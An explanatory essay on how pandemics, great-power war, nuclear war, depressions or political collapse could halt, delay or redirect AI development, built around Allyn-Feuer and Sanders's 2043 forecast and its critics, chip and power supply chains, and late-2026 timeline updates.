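# How global catastrophes and crises could halt, delay or redirect AI development

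## What it would mean for a crisis to derail AI development

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on chip factories, power stations, investors and a fairly small number of researchers, and a large enough disaster could harm any of these. A crisis derails AI development if it begins outside the field and either delays a stated level of AI past a stated date or stops the work towards that level. The relevant crises are pandemics, great-power wars (direct fighting between major military powers), nuclear war, depressions (falls of about 10% or more in a country's output or consumption, usually lasting years) and the collapse of governments.

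Anyone who uses this definition has to choose a level of AI progress and a date. Suppose a war delays an AI milestone from 2035 to 2039. The war has derailed AI if the chosen date is 2036, but not if it is 2040. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), uses 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest on the future of AI. They took their level from the contest rules, which describe AI that can learn, quickly and affordably, to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. This is usually called transformative AI. They interpret the rules strictly, requiring such systems to be in use on a large scale by 2043, so a highly capable but extremely expensive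 system would not qualify.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also count government regulation as a possible derailment, along with a slowdown that AI systems might advise. The narrower sense excludes both, because they are decisions about AI rather than crises from outside it. A war still counts even if rivalry over AI helped start it, because it harms AI development by wrecking factories and breaking supply lines.

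### Five outcomes

People can easily argue past each other about derailment, because a crisis could leave AI in any of five conditions.

A halt means that work towards the milestone stops and nobody can say when it will restart. In a delay, work stops for some years and then developers pick up roughly where they left off, so the milestone arrives late by about the length of the interruption. Slower growth involves no interruption, but it may set the milestone back further in the end, because the gap keeps widening for as long as the slump lasts. According to *Trends in AI*, a running set of measurements from the research institute Epoch AI, the compute (computing power) used to train frontier language models, the most capable text-based systems of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years and a ten-thousandfold increase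 just under six. If a crisis cut growth to two and a half times a year, those increases would take about five and ten years.

Redirection is a change in what developers build AI for, who builds it or where. A government at war might take over the leading companies and set their staff to work on weapons and codebreaking, and overall progress could then slow, hold steady or speed up. The leading work might also move to another country because researchers flee or chips stop arriving. This is a kind of redirection, but it is worth treating separately because development could continue elsewhere even if one country lost it. However, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A crisis that disabled the United States alone would remove most of the world's capacity, and whichever country led next would start with far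 less.

A halt always counts as derailment. A delay or slower growth counts only if it pushes the milestone past the chosen date. Redirecting development or moving it abroad counts only if doing so causes such a delay. Evidence that a war moved a country's scientists into weapons research therefore does not show whether the war slowed science.

### What AI progress needs

The inputs that matter most are chips, electricity, money and researchers.

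AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million of them by late 2025. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan, but production also depends on suppliers elsewhere. Epoch AI says every frontier AI chip needs a logic die to do the calculating, stacks of high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data, and advanced packaging to join the two. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, along with Micron, make most of the memory. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these supplies, which in late 2025 was probably memory. A crisis in South Korea or the Netherlands could therefore hold up chip production even if Taiwan were unaffected.

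The chips then need electricity. One AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares with the peak demand of New York State. Chips sit in warehouses if they arrive before there is power to run them, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

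AI development depends on funding. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI could find a breakdown, and the cost of training a frontier model grows about 3.5-fold a year. Progress would therefore falter if investors merely stopped increasing their funding, even if none of them withdrew it.

Researchers find ways to get more capability from the same hardware. Epoch AI describes software progress as using better algorithms or data to reduce the training compute needed for a given level of capability. Researchers need chips for their experiments but not a new fab each year, so software progress could continue through a crisis that stopped the growth of hardware.

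Different crises strike different inputs first:

| Crisis | Input it strikes first | How the damage reaches AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Researchers and chip supply | Illness and lockdowns keep staff at home; closed borders hold up parts |
| Great-power war | Chips and memory | Fighting, sabotage or sanctions cut fabs off from suppliers or customers |
| Nuclear war | Electricity, and every other input in the countries under attack | Data centres burn or lose power; trade in parts and fuel breaks down |
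| Depression | Money | Investors stop paying for new chips, data centres and fabs |
| Purge or state collapse | Researchers | Scientists flee, lose their posts or die; laboratories lose their funds |

The damage from a crisis usually spreads. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe how a severe pandemic would affect nearly every input to AI development. It would kill some researchers and make others less productive, staff shortages and border closures would disrupt the chip supply chain, and investment in fabs would dry up in the recession that followed. A great-power war could likewise cause a depression, which could bring down a government.

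### Installed stock and new supply

A crisis can cut off the installed stock of AI chips (those already running) while sparing new supply (those that factories produce each year), or the reverse. If every chip factory closed, the installed stock would keep running and trouble would build up slowly as chips wore out, just as most drivers would still be driving a year after every car factory closed.

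The comparison fails in one respect. The world's car fleet grows slowly, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which would mean that about two thirds of the compute at the end of that year was new. AI developers have come to rely on rapid growth far more than drivers do, and losing new supply would take it away. They would keep the compute they had, but the amount used for training could not keep growing fivefold a year for long.

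How long developers could manage without new chips depends partly on how long their existing ones last. AI chips generally last for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, though experts dispute the exact figure, and most of those now in use are fairly new. Epoch AI also found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model that developers trained on it. That figure reflects the arrival of better chips as much as wear, so developers would probably use old chips for frontier models for longer if no better ones came. Computing capacity could also keep growing for a while after deliveries stopped because, as Epoch AI notes, chips can take additional time after delivery to come online. The leading developers use only part of the world's AI compute, so they could buy capacity from other users, or a government could seize it for them. Better software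 would also continue to get more capability from the same chips.

A crisis that destroys data centres but spares the chip factories would cut computing power immediately, but recovery may be fast. Suppose a third of all AI chips are destroyed. If two thirds of the original stock arrived within a single year, six months of deliveries at the same rate would replace the loss, provided that there are buildings and power for the new chips. Large data centres take about two years to build, so restoring buildings and power could take longer than replacing the chips.

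### How the chance of a crisis grows with time

Whether a crisis derails AI also depends on whether it comes soon enough. Forecasters usually start from an annual hazard: the chance that an event happens in any one year, given that it has not happened yet. Call this chance *p*. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance that the event happens at least once in those *T* years is whatever remains:

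1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

If an event happens about once a century, its annual probability *p* is 1%. The chance of avoiding it for 20 years is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the chance that it happens in that time is about 18%. Over five years, the chance is only about 5%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders apply this arithmetic to a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza. A forecast's horizon, the number of years it covers, therefore matters about as much as the rarity of the event.

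The formula holds only if the hazard stays the same from year to year, which it may not. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect progress in AI to make war more likely, because a country that sees a rival close to transformative AI may fear for its exports and military standing, and may attack while it still can. If they are right, the last years before the milestone would be the most dangerous, and a calculation from the historical average would understate their risk.

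A crisis within the horizon derails AI development only if it does enough damage to delay the milestone past the date. Forecasters express this as a conditional probability, the chance of such a delay given that the crisis has happened. If half of all once-a-century crises would cause such a delay, the 18% chance of a crisis over 20 years becomes a 9% chance of derailment.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

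By late 2026 AI had begun to speed up its own development, and several forecasters had brought their dates sharply forward. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work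 arrives before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down. Others expect a longer wait. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions to METR's findings, records that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2030, and that there are many sceptics. The milestone has not arrived yet. In November 2026, none of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real work tasks, according to the institute's *Our latest work*. The nearer the milestone is, the less time there is for a crisis to derail AI development first. A once-a-century event has about a 15% chance of happening before 2043, but only about a 2% chance in the next two years.

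Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already accepted this point. They expected transformative AI, if it came by 2043 at all, to come near the end of that period, and they advised readers who expected it within five or ten years to cut their derailment odds substantially. Forecasting results since then give some reason to take short horizons seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most.

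Even so, one milestone may arrive long before another. AI that automates research or office work could perhaps run on existing chips. Transformative AI in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's strict sense must also do physical work cheaply and on a large scale, which requires robots and possibly far more chips. A war that came too late to prevent the automation of office work might still delay transformative AI by years.

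A pandemic, a great-power war, a nuclear war, a depression or a political collapse might stop AI progress, slow it, speed it up or redirect it. One view, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders share, is that a catastrophe could well delay advanced AI by years, because its supply chains are fragile and such events are likely enough over two decades to matter. A second view is that AI would withstand most crises, because much of the installed hardware and the research would survive, and advanced AI may arrive before a crisis does. A third is that a crisis would speed AI up, because governments at war and employers short of workers would spend more on it.

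## The view that a catastrophe could well delay advanced AI by years

The most detailed case for this view comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023). Their figures imply a chance of about 40% that a war, a pandemic or a depression would push transformative AI past 2043 in a world otherwise on course to reach it by then. They put the overall chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4%, but crises account for very little of their pessimism.

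### Ten conditions and a small product

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's working target is AI that does nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. Neither vehicles that automated every driving job nor AI that did half of all valuable work would meet it. The judges of the contest they entered had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten conditions that must all hold. They estimate the probability of each one given that the earlier ones hold, then multiply the ten probabilities. They repeat the exercise for 2100 as a check on the method.

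| Condition | Chance by 2043 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| A human's worth of AI work costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Industry produces cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Industry produces enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
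| AI systems do not themselves bring about a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depression does not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 41% |

The probabilities of the five technical conditions alone multiply to about 1%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be small. But they point out that the same method gives 41% for 2100, so they attribute the low estimate for 2043 to the shortage of time.

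The 70% figure for war is the chance that war does not push the milestone past 2043 in a world that would otherwise have reached it by then. It includes cases where a war happens, and even slows AI, but the milestone still arrives in time. One reader objected that the technical conditions, if met at all, would be met only just before 2043, leaving hardly any time for a crisis to cause a delay. The authors replied that the crises they have in mind would strike earlier, while the world is still progressing toward the milestone.

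### War, pandemics and depression

War contributes most to the risk. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40% chance that a severe war breaks out by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war delays transformative AI past the date. Together these imply a 30% chance of a delay caused by war, which leaves the 70% shown in the table. Most of the 40% comes from the possibility that China invades Taiwan, which they put at about 36% over 15 years by extending a forecast from a small group of superforecasters. They separately estimate a 10% chance of nuclear war between great powers and a 70% chance that it would cause the delay if it happened.

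The 75% rests mainly on what an invasion would do to the chipmaker TSMC. Its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had said nobody could run its factories by force, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers of materials, chemicals, spare parts and software in Europe, Japan and the United States. Even a quick and bloodless invasion would bring sanctions that cut those links. Taiwanese staff might refuse to work, any of the parties might sabotage the machines, and if China did get the factories running, it might keep the chips. War could also harm the research itself. Many leading AI researchers live around San Francisco or in London, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think losing thousands of them to death, the draft or evacuation could set the field back by years. They go no higher than 75% because the fighting might stay limited, or might begin when transformative AI was nearly finished.

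Their reasoning about pandemics is looser. They put the chance of a pandemic on the scale of 1918 at 18%, but the chance that a natural pandemic delays AI past 2043 at only 5%. In effect, they expect fewer than three in ten such pandemics to delay AI that long, because vaccines might arrive quickly, AI might help to develop treatments, and any delay might be short. For engineered pandemics, they start from published forecasts of about 2% to 6%. They lower this to between 1% and 3% because some of these pandemics would do too little damage or come too late, but they also reason that better biotechnology and AI could raise the danger to between 4% and 12%. They settle on 5%, which is more a compromise between the two ranges than a calculation. The chance that neither kind of pandemic derails AI is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

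They count one depression that slowed technology in about 200 years of American history, the Great Depression, and so estimate a 10% chance of another in 20 years. They assume that half of such depressions would delay AI past the date, which gives 5%, but they offer little support for that assumption. One reader pointed out that growth in the size of AI models and in the computing power used to train them showed no sign of slowing after past financial crises, and guessed that one crisis in ten would do serious harm. Using one in ten instead of one half would reduce the 5% to 1%.

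The chance that none of the three causes a derailment is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or just under 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of derailment. War accounts for most of this, since without it the total would be about 14%. Using the reader's lower figure for depressions would only reduce the 40% to 38%.

Removing all three crises from the forecast raises the probability of transformative AI by 2043 from 0.4% to about 0.7%. Assuming instead that AI is certain to become cheap enough to run would raise it to 2.5%. The crisis estimates therefore matter most to people who reject the rest of the argument. Someone who thought transformative AI 80% likely by 2043 in a world without crises, and who accepted the crisis estimates, would have to lower that probability to 48%.

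The derailment risk also depends heavily on the deadline. By 2100 the three crisis factors multiply to 84%, a derailment risk of only 16%, even though a period almost four times as long gives wars and pandemics many more chances to happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain that a war could set AI back by decades and still leave time to recover before 2100, so only lasting damage would count.

### Whether progress in AI provokes war

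Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that progress in AI makes war more likely, largely because a rival would fear for its exports and military standing. They doubt that a rival would expect to share in the gains. The United States might tax or nationalise the technology and share the proceeds with American workers who lost their jobs, but a Russian leader would have little reason to expect the same for Russians. A government that decided to act in time might use nuclear or conventional weapons, cyberattacks or economic measures. They add that AI could upset the balance of power by improving weapons.

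These considerations seem to raise their estimate only modestly, though they call the increase substantial. Before allowing for AI, they lean towards about 30% for an invasion of Taiwan and 10% for a global war. The combined chance would be 30% if every global war began over Taiwan, and 37% if the two risks were independent. Raising it to 40% therefore adds between three and ten percentage points. Someone who rejected the argument completely and kept the war risk at 30% would still get a 22.5% chance that war derails AI, instead of 30%.

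Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that foreign governments may come to fear that advanced AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every domain indefinitely. Even if such an advantage is technically impossible, a government that believed in it and thought its country's survival was at stake might start a preventive war and accept the risk that it would turn nuclear.

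American promises of good behaviour might not remove the fear. Patell and Guest point out that a promise made today is weak evidence of how a country would act once it had become far more powerful, and that its leaders and their aims can change in the meantime. They are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure whether the advantage is possible, or whether the United States would use it to destroy them, because those rivals need less reassurance.

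Specialists disagree widely on how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest put the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme, and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low one. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash also consider a motive that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leave out: a state might go to war to secure the benefits of AGI for itself, as well as to deny them to a rival. A preventive war could be worse for AI than a war over territory, because the attacker would deliberately target data centres, fabs and researchers.

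### Objections and replies

Readers raised three further objections to the crisis estimates when the essay appeared online, and the authors gave ground on two of them.

One reader suspected that treating wars and depressions as separate hazards could count the same disaster twice, because the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War arguably formed a single chain of causes. The authors replied that the worst wars, pandemics and slumps of the past century looked fairly independent to them, and that they had tried to estimate each risk on the assumption that the others did not occur. If they did that correctly, multiplying the three estimates is legitimate. They probably did not do so for depressions, because they counted past slumps without asking whether a war had helped to cause them. But the error cannot be large. Even if every damaging pandemic and depression occurred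 alongside a damaging war, the combined risk would be 30%, the figure for war alone.

A second objection was that the method subtracts probability for events that would slow AI but adds none for events that would speed it up, such as a war that set off a race between governments. One critic tried adding three accelerants at 5% each: an international race, breakthroughs made by an expensive superintelligence, and a boom in investment. The overall forecast rose from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it rose to about 3%. The critic conceded that it would be harder to put a world decades away from transformative AI on course than to derail one that was barely on course. The authors agreed that they had set aside no probability for such events and that it would be very reasonable to do so.

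This concession weakens the 0.4% more than the 40%. Another reader guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had a 20% chance of making transformative AI by 2043 more likely, with a higher chance if the war came before about 2030 and almost no chance if it came in 2041. That guess and the essay's 75% could both be right, since one invasion in five might speed AI up while most of the others delayed it.

The third objection concerned TSMC. Samsung seemed to be only about one generation behind it and Intel perhaps two, and Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had recently used Samsung's factories for some of its best products. The authors answered that transformative AI was entirely feasible without TSMC, but that losing the company would probably cause a delay of a handful of years. Nvidia would have to outbid other customers for Samsung's capacity and adapt its designs to Samsung's process.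 Samsung would then have to fix early production faults, and somebody would have to build new fabs to replace the lost volume. If transformative AI was likely to come in the last five or ten years before 2043, they wrote, such a delay might have a 50/50 chance of pushing it past that date. That is lower than the essay's 75%, although the essay's figure also covers nuclear war.

They conceded more when a critic pointed out a tension between two of their own conditions. Their forecast requires an enormous increase in chip production, but in a world that had achieved this, Taiwan would probably have a much smaller share of production. They called this a great criticism and said their odds might be too high because they had relied too much on where fabs were at the time.

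### What progress since 2023 changes

The technical half of the forecast has held up poorly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave their lowest probability, 16%, to AGI being cheap to run, based on a comparison with the human brain. They estimated that a brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient, and they expected hardware to narrow that gap by at most a factor of 100 within 15 years. Other forecasts based on biological comparisons have turned out too slow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the best known of them, notes that a 2023 revision moved that forecast's median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, and that even 2043 now seems late.

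Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that AI short of their milestone would do much to speed up its own development. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, counts heavily against that view. In another software advance, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. In Dwarkesh Patel's early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive said that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at his company, and that its yearly revenue had grown from about $100 million to between $9 billion and $10 billion in two years. Such growth weakens Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' worry that investors would not pay for enough chips and power stations while the returns were uncertain.

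Other parts of their technical case are stronger. Amodei acknowledges that models learn from trillions of words, far more than any person encounters, although he thinks this may not matter in the end. Large numbers of cheap robots are still a separate requirement, and better coding and mathematics do not automatically produce them.

As the technical doubts shrink, crises account for more of the remaining uncertainty. If a reader treats success on the algorithms, the learning and the running costs as certain and leaves the other seven probabilities unchanged, the forecast rises to about 10%. Removing the three crises would then raise it to 17%, a difference of seven percentage points, compared with less than one under the original estimates.

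But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own advice to readers who expect the milestone within five to ten years implies that the crisis estimates must change. If transformative AI would otherwise arrive in 2031, even a ten-year delay would not push it past 2043. A crisis would therefore be less likely to cause a long enough delay, and also less likely to happen in the first place. Their account of how a war would cause damage does not depend on the date, since advanced chips still come mostly from Taiwan and replacing its fabs would still take years. Their argument about provocation becomes stronger as the milestone gets closer, because rivals have more to fear.

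### Others who expect a delay

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a more recent online essay, argues for the view without assuming that AI causes the war. The author thinks China could well attack Taiwan for older reasons before either government takes AGI seriously, whereas most AI forecasts treat a conflict over Taiwan as a fight about AI. Xi Jinping is in his seventies and may want to settle the matter in his lifetime, and China's leaders may expect slower growth and an ageing population to weaken their position later. The author says such a war would "almost certainly" slow AI by cutting off compute, and faults forecasters for leaving it out without saying so. If leaders then began to take AGI seriously during the war, each side might start a secret crash programme and sabotage the other's, which could delay AGI further. The author accepts that readers who are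 confident that superintelligence will be well under way before 2030 should give this argument less weight.

Amodei accepts that a crisis could cause a long delay but thinks it much less likely. He told Patel that he was 90% confident of what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within ten years. He put about a 5% chance on events such as an invasion of Taiwan, missile strikes on the fabs or turmoil inside several AI companies delaying it by a decade. His 5% is not directly comparable with the 40% from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, because he was describing a ten-year delay to AI that he expects within a few years, while they count a delay of any length that pushes an already late arrival past 2043.

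## The views that AI would withstand a crisis or be speeded up by one

People who expect AI to withstand most crises can accept nearly everything Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say about what a war would do to Taiwan's factories. They disagree with the pair about how much the damage would affect the leading AI developers, and for how long. People who expect a crisis to speed AI up also claim that frightened governments would give developers more money, chips and electricity than they get in peacetime.

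### The case for resilience

The oldest version of the view that AI would withstand a crisis comes from the history of computing. Moore's law is strictly the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog essay, applies the name to a longer run of exponential growth that began before the microchip. The essay argues that neither the world wars nor the Great Depression meaningfully changed the long-term path of this growth, although the fortunes of individual computer companies swung wildly.

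The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives a possible reason for such steadiness in *Singularity is Near Appendix*. In his simplest model, the speed of computation *V* is proportional to the world's knowledge *W*, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the speed of computation:

*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Together these make knowledge grow exponentially, at the rate *c*₁*c*₂. A disaster that wiped out half the world's knowledge would therefore set progress back by only one doubling time, which Kurzweil estimated at about a year for computer power at the time. But the model has no term for factories, investors or researchers, and growth returns to its old pace only if *c*₁ and *c*₂ stay the same. A crisis that halved *c*₂ would halve the growth rate, and progress would fall further behind its earlier course until *c*₂ recovered.

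The long trend is also a poor guide to frontier AI, which has grown much faster. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, with cheaper computing contributing only about a 1.4-fold improvement and higher spending the remaining 3.5-fold. If a crisis froze budgets but computing prices kept falling at the same rate, a hundredfold increase in compute would take about 13 years instead of just under three. A five-year delay is also easy to miss on a graph covering a century, but it would be long enough to make a forecast for a specific date wrong.

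Most people who now argue that AI development would withstand a crisis point to particular inputs. Chips already installed would keep running through any crisis that spared the data centres and their power supply. In 2023, one reader of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay went further and thought AGI could probably arrive by 2043 without any expansion of chip production. If so, a crisis that held production at its existing level would do little to delay AGI, though one that stopped production altogether still might delay it. The argument from installed chips is weakest for a war in which one side attacks data centres or the power grid, because those chips would be among the first losses.

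AI companies might also outbid other buyers for whatever chips remained. When a reader suggested that Nvidia could move its orders to Samsung, Sanders doubted that it would win a bidding war, because Apple was then making about $10 billion a month in profit that it would lose without chips. He added that the situation might be no better in 2035. If Nvidia had become the world's largest chip customer by then, it might already be using all of Samsung's capacity as well as TSMC's.

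Sanders's first point has probably weakened as AI companies have grown richer, but his second has become stronger for the same reason. The most AI companies can gain by outbidding other buyers depends on how much of the supply they already use. If they use 20% of a component's output, they could in principle get five times as much by buying all of it, but if they already use 80%, they could get only a quarter more. Outbidding would therefore help most with inputs that AI shares with many other industries, such as electricity, and least with those made mainly for AI.

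AI research is fairly easy to move, because researchers mostly write code and run experiments on distant computers. In 2020 many of them had to do so from home. Remote work would help in a pandemic that confined people to their homes but left data centres staffed and networks running. It would help much less if many researchers died or were conscripted. It could also conflict with a government's wish for secrecy, since staff on a classified project usually have to work in guarded buildings.

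Chip production is harder to move, but the move has begun. TSMC opened an advanced fab in Arizona in late 2024 and has committed more than $100 billion to further American fabs, packaging plants and a research centre, according to *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025). TSMC's foreign suppliers would mostly survive an invasion of Taiwan and could equip fabs elsewhere. However, in 2025 chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. TSMC's staff would also be hard to replace. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites reports that much of the company's advantage lies in its engineers and in knowledge that only a few people hold. If those people were trapped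 or killed, new factories would be slow to restore production.

China's experience partly tests whether AI can progress when chips are scarce. The Biden administration cut off China's access to the most advanced chips and the tools to make them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that Chinese developers nevertheless trailed their American competitors by only a few months in August 2025. One, DeepSeek, had matched leading models with far fewer chips. But DeepSeek had to delay its next model because it lacked computing power, and its chief executive called access to advanced chips the company's most serious problem.

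This is evidence of resilience, but the shock was mild. Chinese companies could still buy some foreign chips, smuggle others and use domestic ones. They could also avoid some dead ends by studying what better-supplied American developers had achieved. If a war over Taiwan left every country short of chips, no developer would have a better-supplied rival to learn from.

### How much short timelines help

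If advanced AI is only a few years away, most crises will come too late to stop it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, or about 2.7% a year. At that rate, the chance that such a war starts is about 5% within two years and about 13% within five.

This argument depends on the AI forecast behind it, and forecasts have moved back and forth. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that it was reasonable to ignore an unrelated war when many people expected a rapid takeoff in AI around 2027, but less reasonable once the predicted dates slipped. One model it cites put the full automation of coding in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034, which left several more years for a war to come first. The late-2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues restored much of the argument's force, but the argument could weaken again if AI progress disappoints.

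The 2.7% may also be too low for the next few years, even if it is right on average. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that Xi Jinping has ordered China's army to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. They add that cutting off American chip supplies will become less valuable once TSMC's overseas plants can operate independently, which gives China a reason to act sooner. The order does not commit China to invading, and they also list reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and doubts about the army's readiness. Still, if the risk is concentrated in the years when advanced AI arrives, short timelines offer less protection than the average suggests.

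Amodei is close to the view that AI would withstand a crisis. He puts the chance of a ten-year delay at about 5%, though his figure does not cover the automation of all physical work.

### The case for acceleration or redirection

The argument that a crisis would speed up AI development is based on fear of rivals. The paper *Against Racing to AGI* defines "AGI Racing", which it opposes, as the view that powerful countries serve their own interests by building highly capable AI before their competitors. A government that believed this would have good reason to keep developing AI through a crisis, and perhaps to spend more on it.

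Senior American officials have openly worried about rivals gaining advanced AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick quote a former special adviser to President Biden, who said he would not want to live in a world where China had AGI and the United States did not. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that neither country could risk letting the other gain a decisive advantage. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance promised to block adversaries' paths to threatening AI capabilities. Other writers have proposed a national AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. None of these people was predicting what would happen in a depression or a war, but leaders who talk this way in peacetime would probably not let their AI companies fail during a crisis.

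A commenter in the online discussion *Finance and AI timelines* considers what would happen if a depression left private investors without the money for ever larger models. The commenter thinks it unlikely that this would cripple the United States or leave China as the only contender. More probably, both governments would use public funds to continue development, because each would fear losing the race.

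Besides giving grants, governments can promise to buy computing capacity for, say, ten years, which lets a company borrow to build a data centre that would otherwise look too risky. They can waive planning and environmental rules that delay power stations. They can also decide who gets scarce supplies. During the Korean War, the US Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which let the president give military orders priority over others. In a chip shortage, such powers could get AI developers chips that they couldn't get by outbidding other buyers.

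Employers might push in the same direction. When a war or a pandemic leaves too few workers, wages rise and employers can justify paying more for automation. An AI system that costs $30 an hour to run is not worth using in place of a worker paid $25 an hour, but it is if the wage rises to $35. A depression would have the opposite effect, because more people would be looking for work and willing to accept lower pay.

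By the autumn of 2026 the American government had drawn closer to the AI industry without being prompted by a great-power war. In September the White House announced an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with AI companies, and Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

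The armed forces were also adapting AI for their own purposes. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the first wide deployments of frontier models tuned for military use and a hurried transfer of classified work away from Anthropic's systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and two months later a Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

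These steps are good evidence that governments redirect AI, but weaker evidence that they speed it up. Tuning an existing model for military use takes far less computing power than training a new one, so armed forces can benefit from general progress without contributing much to it. A war would probably redirect AI further towards weapons, intelligence analysis and cyberattacks. Some of that work would carry over to civilian AI. A system that finds flaws in an enemy's software is also good at writing and checking code, but researchers may learn little about general reasoning from one that guides a drone to its target.

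If the state already backs AI strongly in peacetime and investors already fund most of what the chip supply allows, a crisis cannot increase the effort put into AI as much as it could for a neglected technology.

### Whether more money would bring more progress

Sanders expects crises to delay AI, but he wrote in 2023 that millions of clever people could work on AI research and do not, because nobody is willing to pay for them. A crisis that made governments willing to pay would remove that limit and could speed up AI development.

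He also explained why more labour might achieve less than people expect. Suppose AI research depends equally on labour and on capital, which here mostly means chips, and that adding more of one without the other brings diminishing returns. Sanders thought that on such assumptions even a fourfold increase in the productivity of researchers might not transform the pace of progress. A simple formula that fits his description is

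research output = √(labour × compute)

If research output is proportional to the square root of labour times compute, four times the labour with the same compute gives only twice the output. If a war halves the available compute and a government responds by tripling the research workforce, output rises by about 22%, because √(3 × 0.5) is about 1.22. If the war instead removes three quarters of the compute, output falls by about 13% even with the larger workforce. Progress can therefore speed up or slow down when spending rises, depending on how many chips survive.

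The formula is crude, and by late 2026 it probably understated the importance of chips. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and they run on the same kind of chips that researchers need for experiments. Losing chips would therefore reduce research labour as well as the capacity to run experiments. Governments could not quickly replace that labour by hiring, because training a person to do frontier research takes years.

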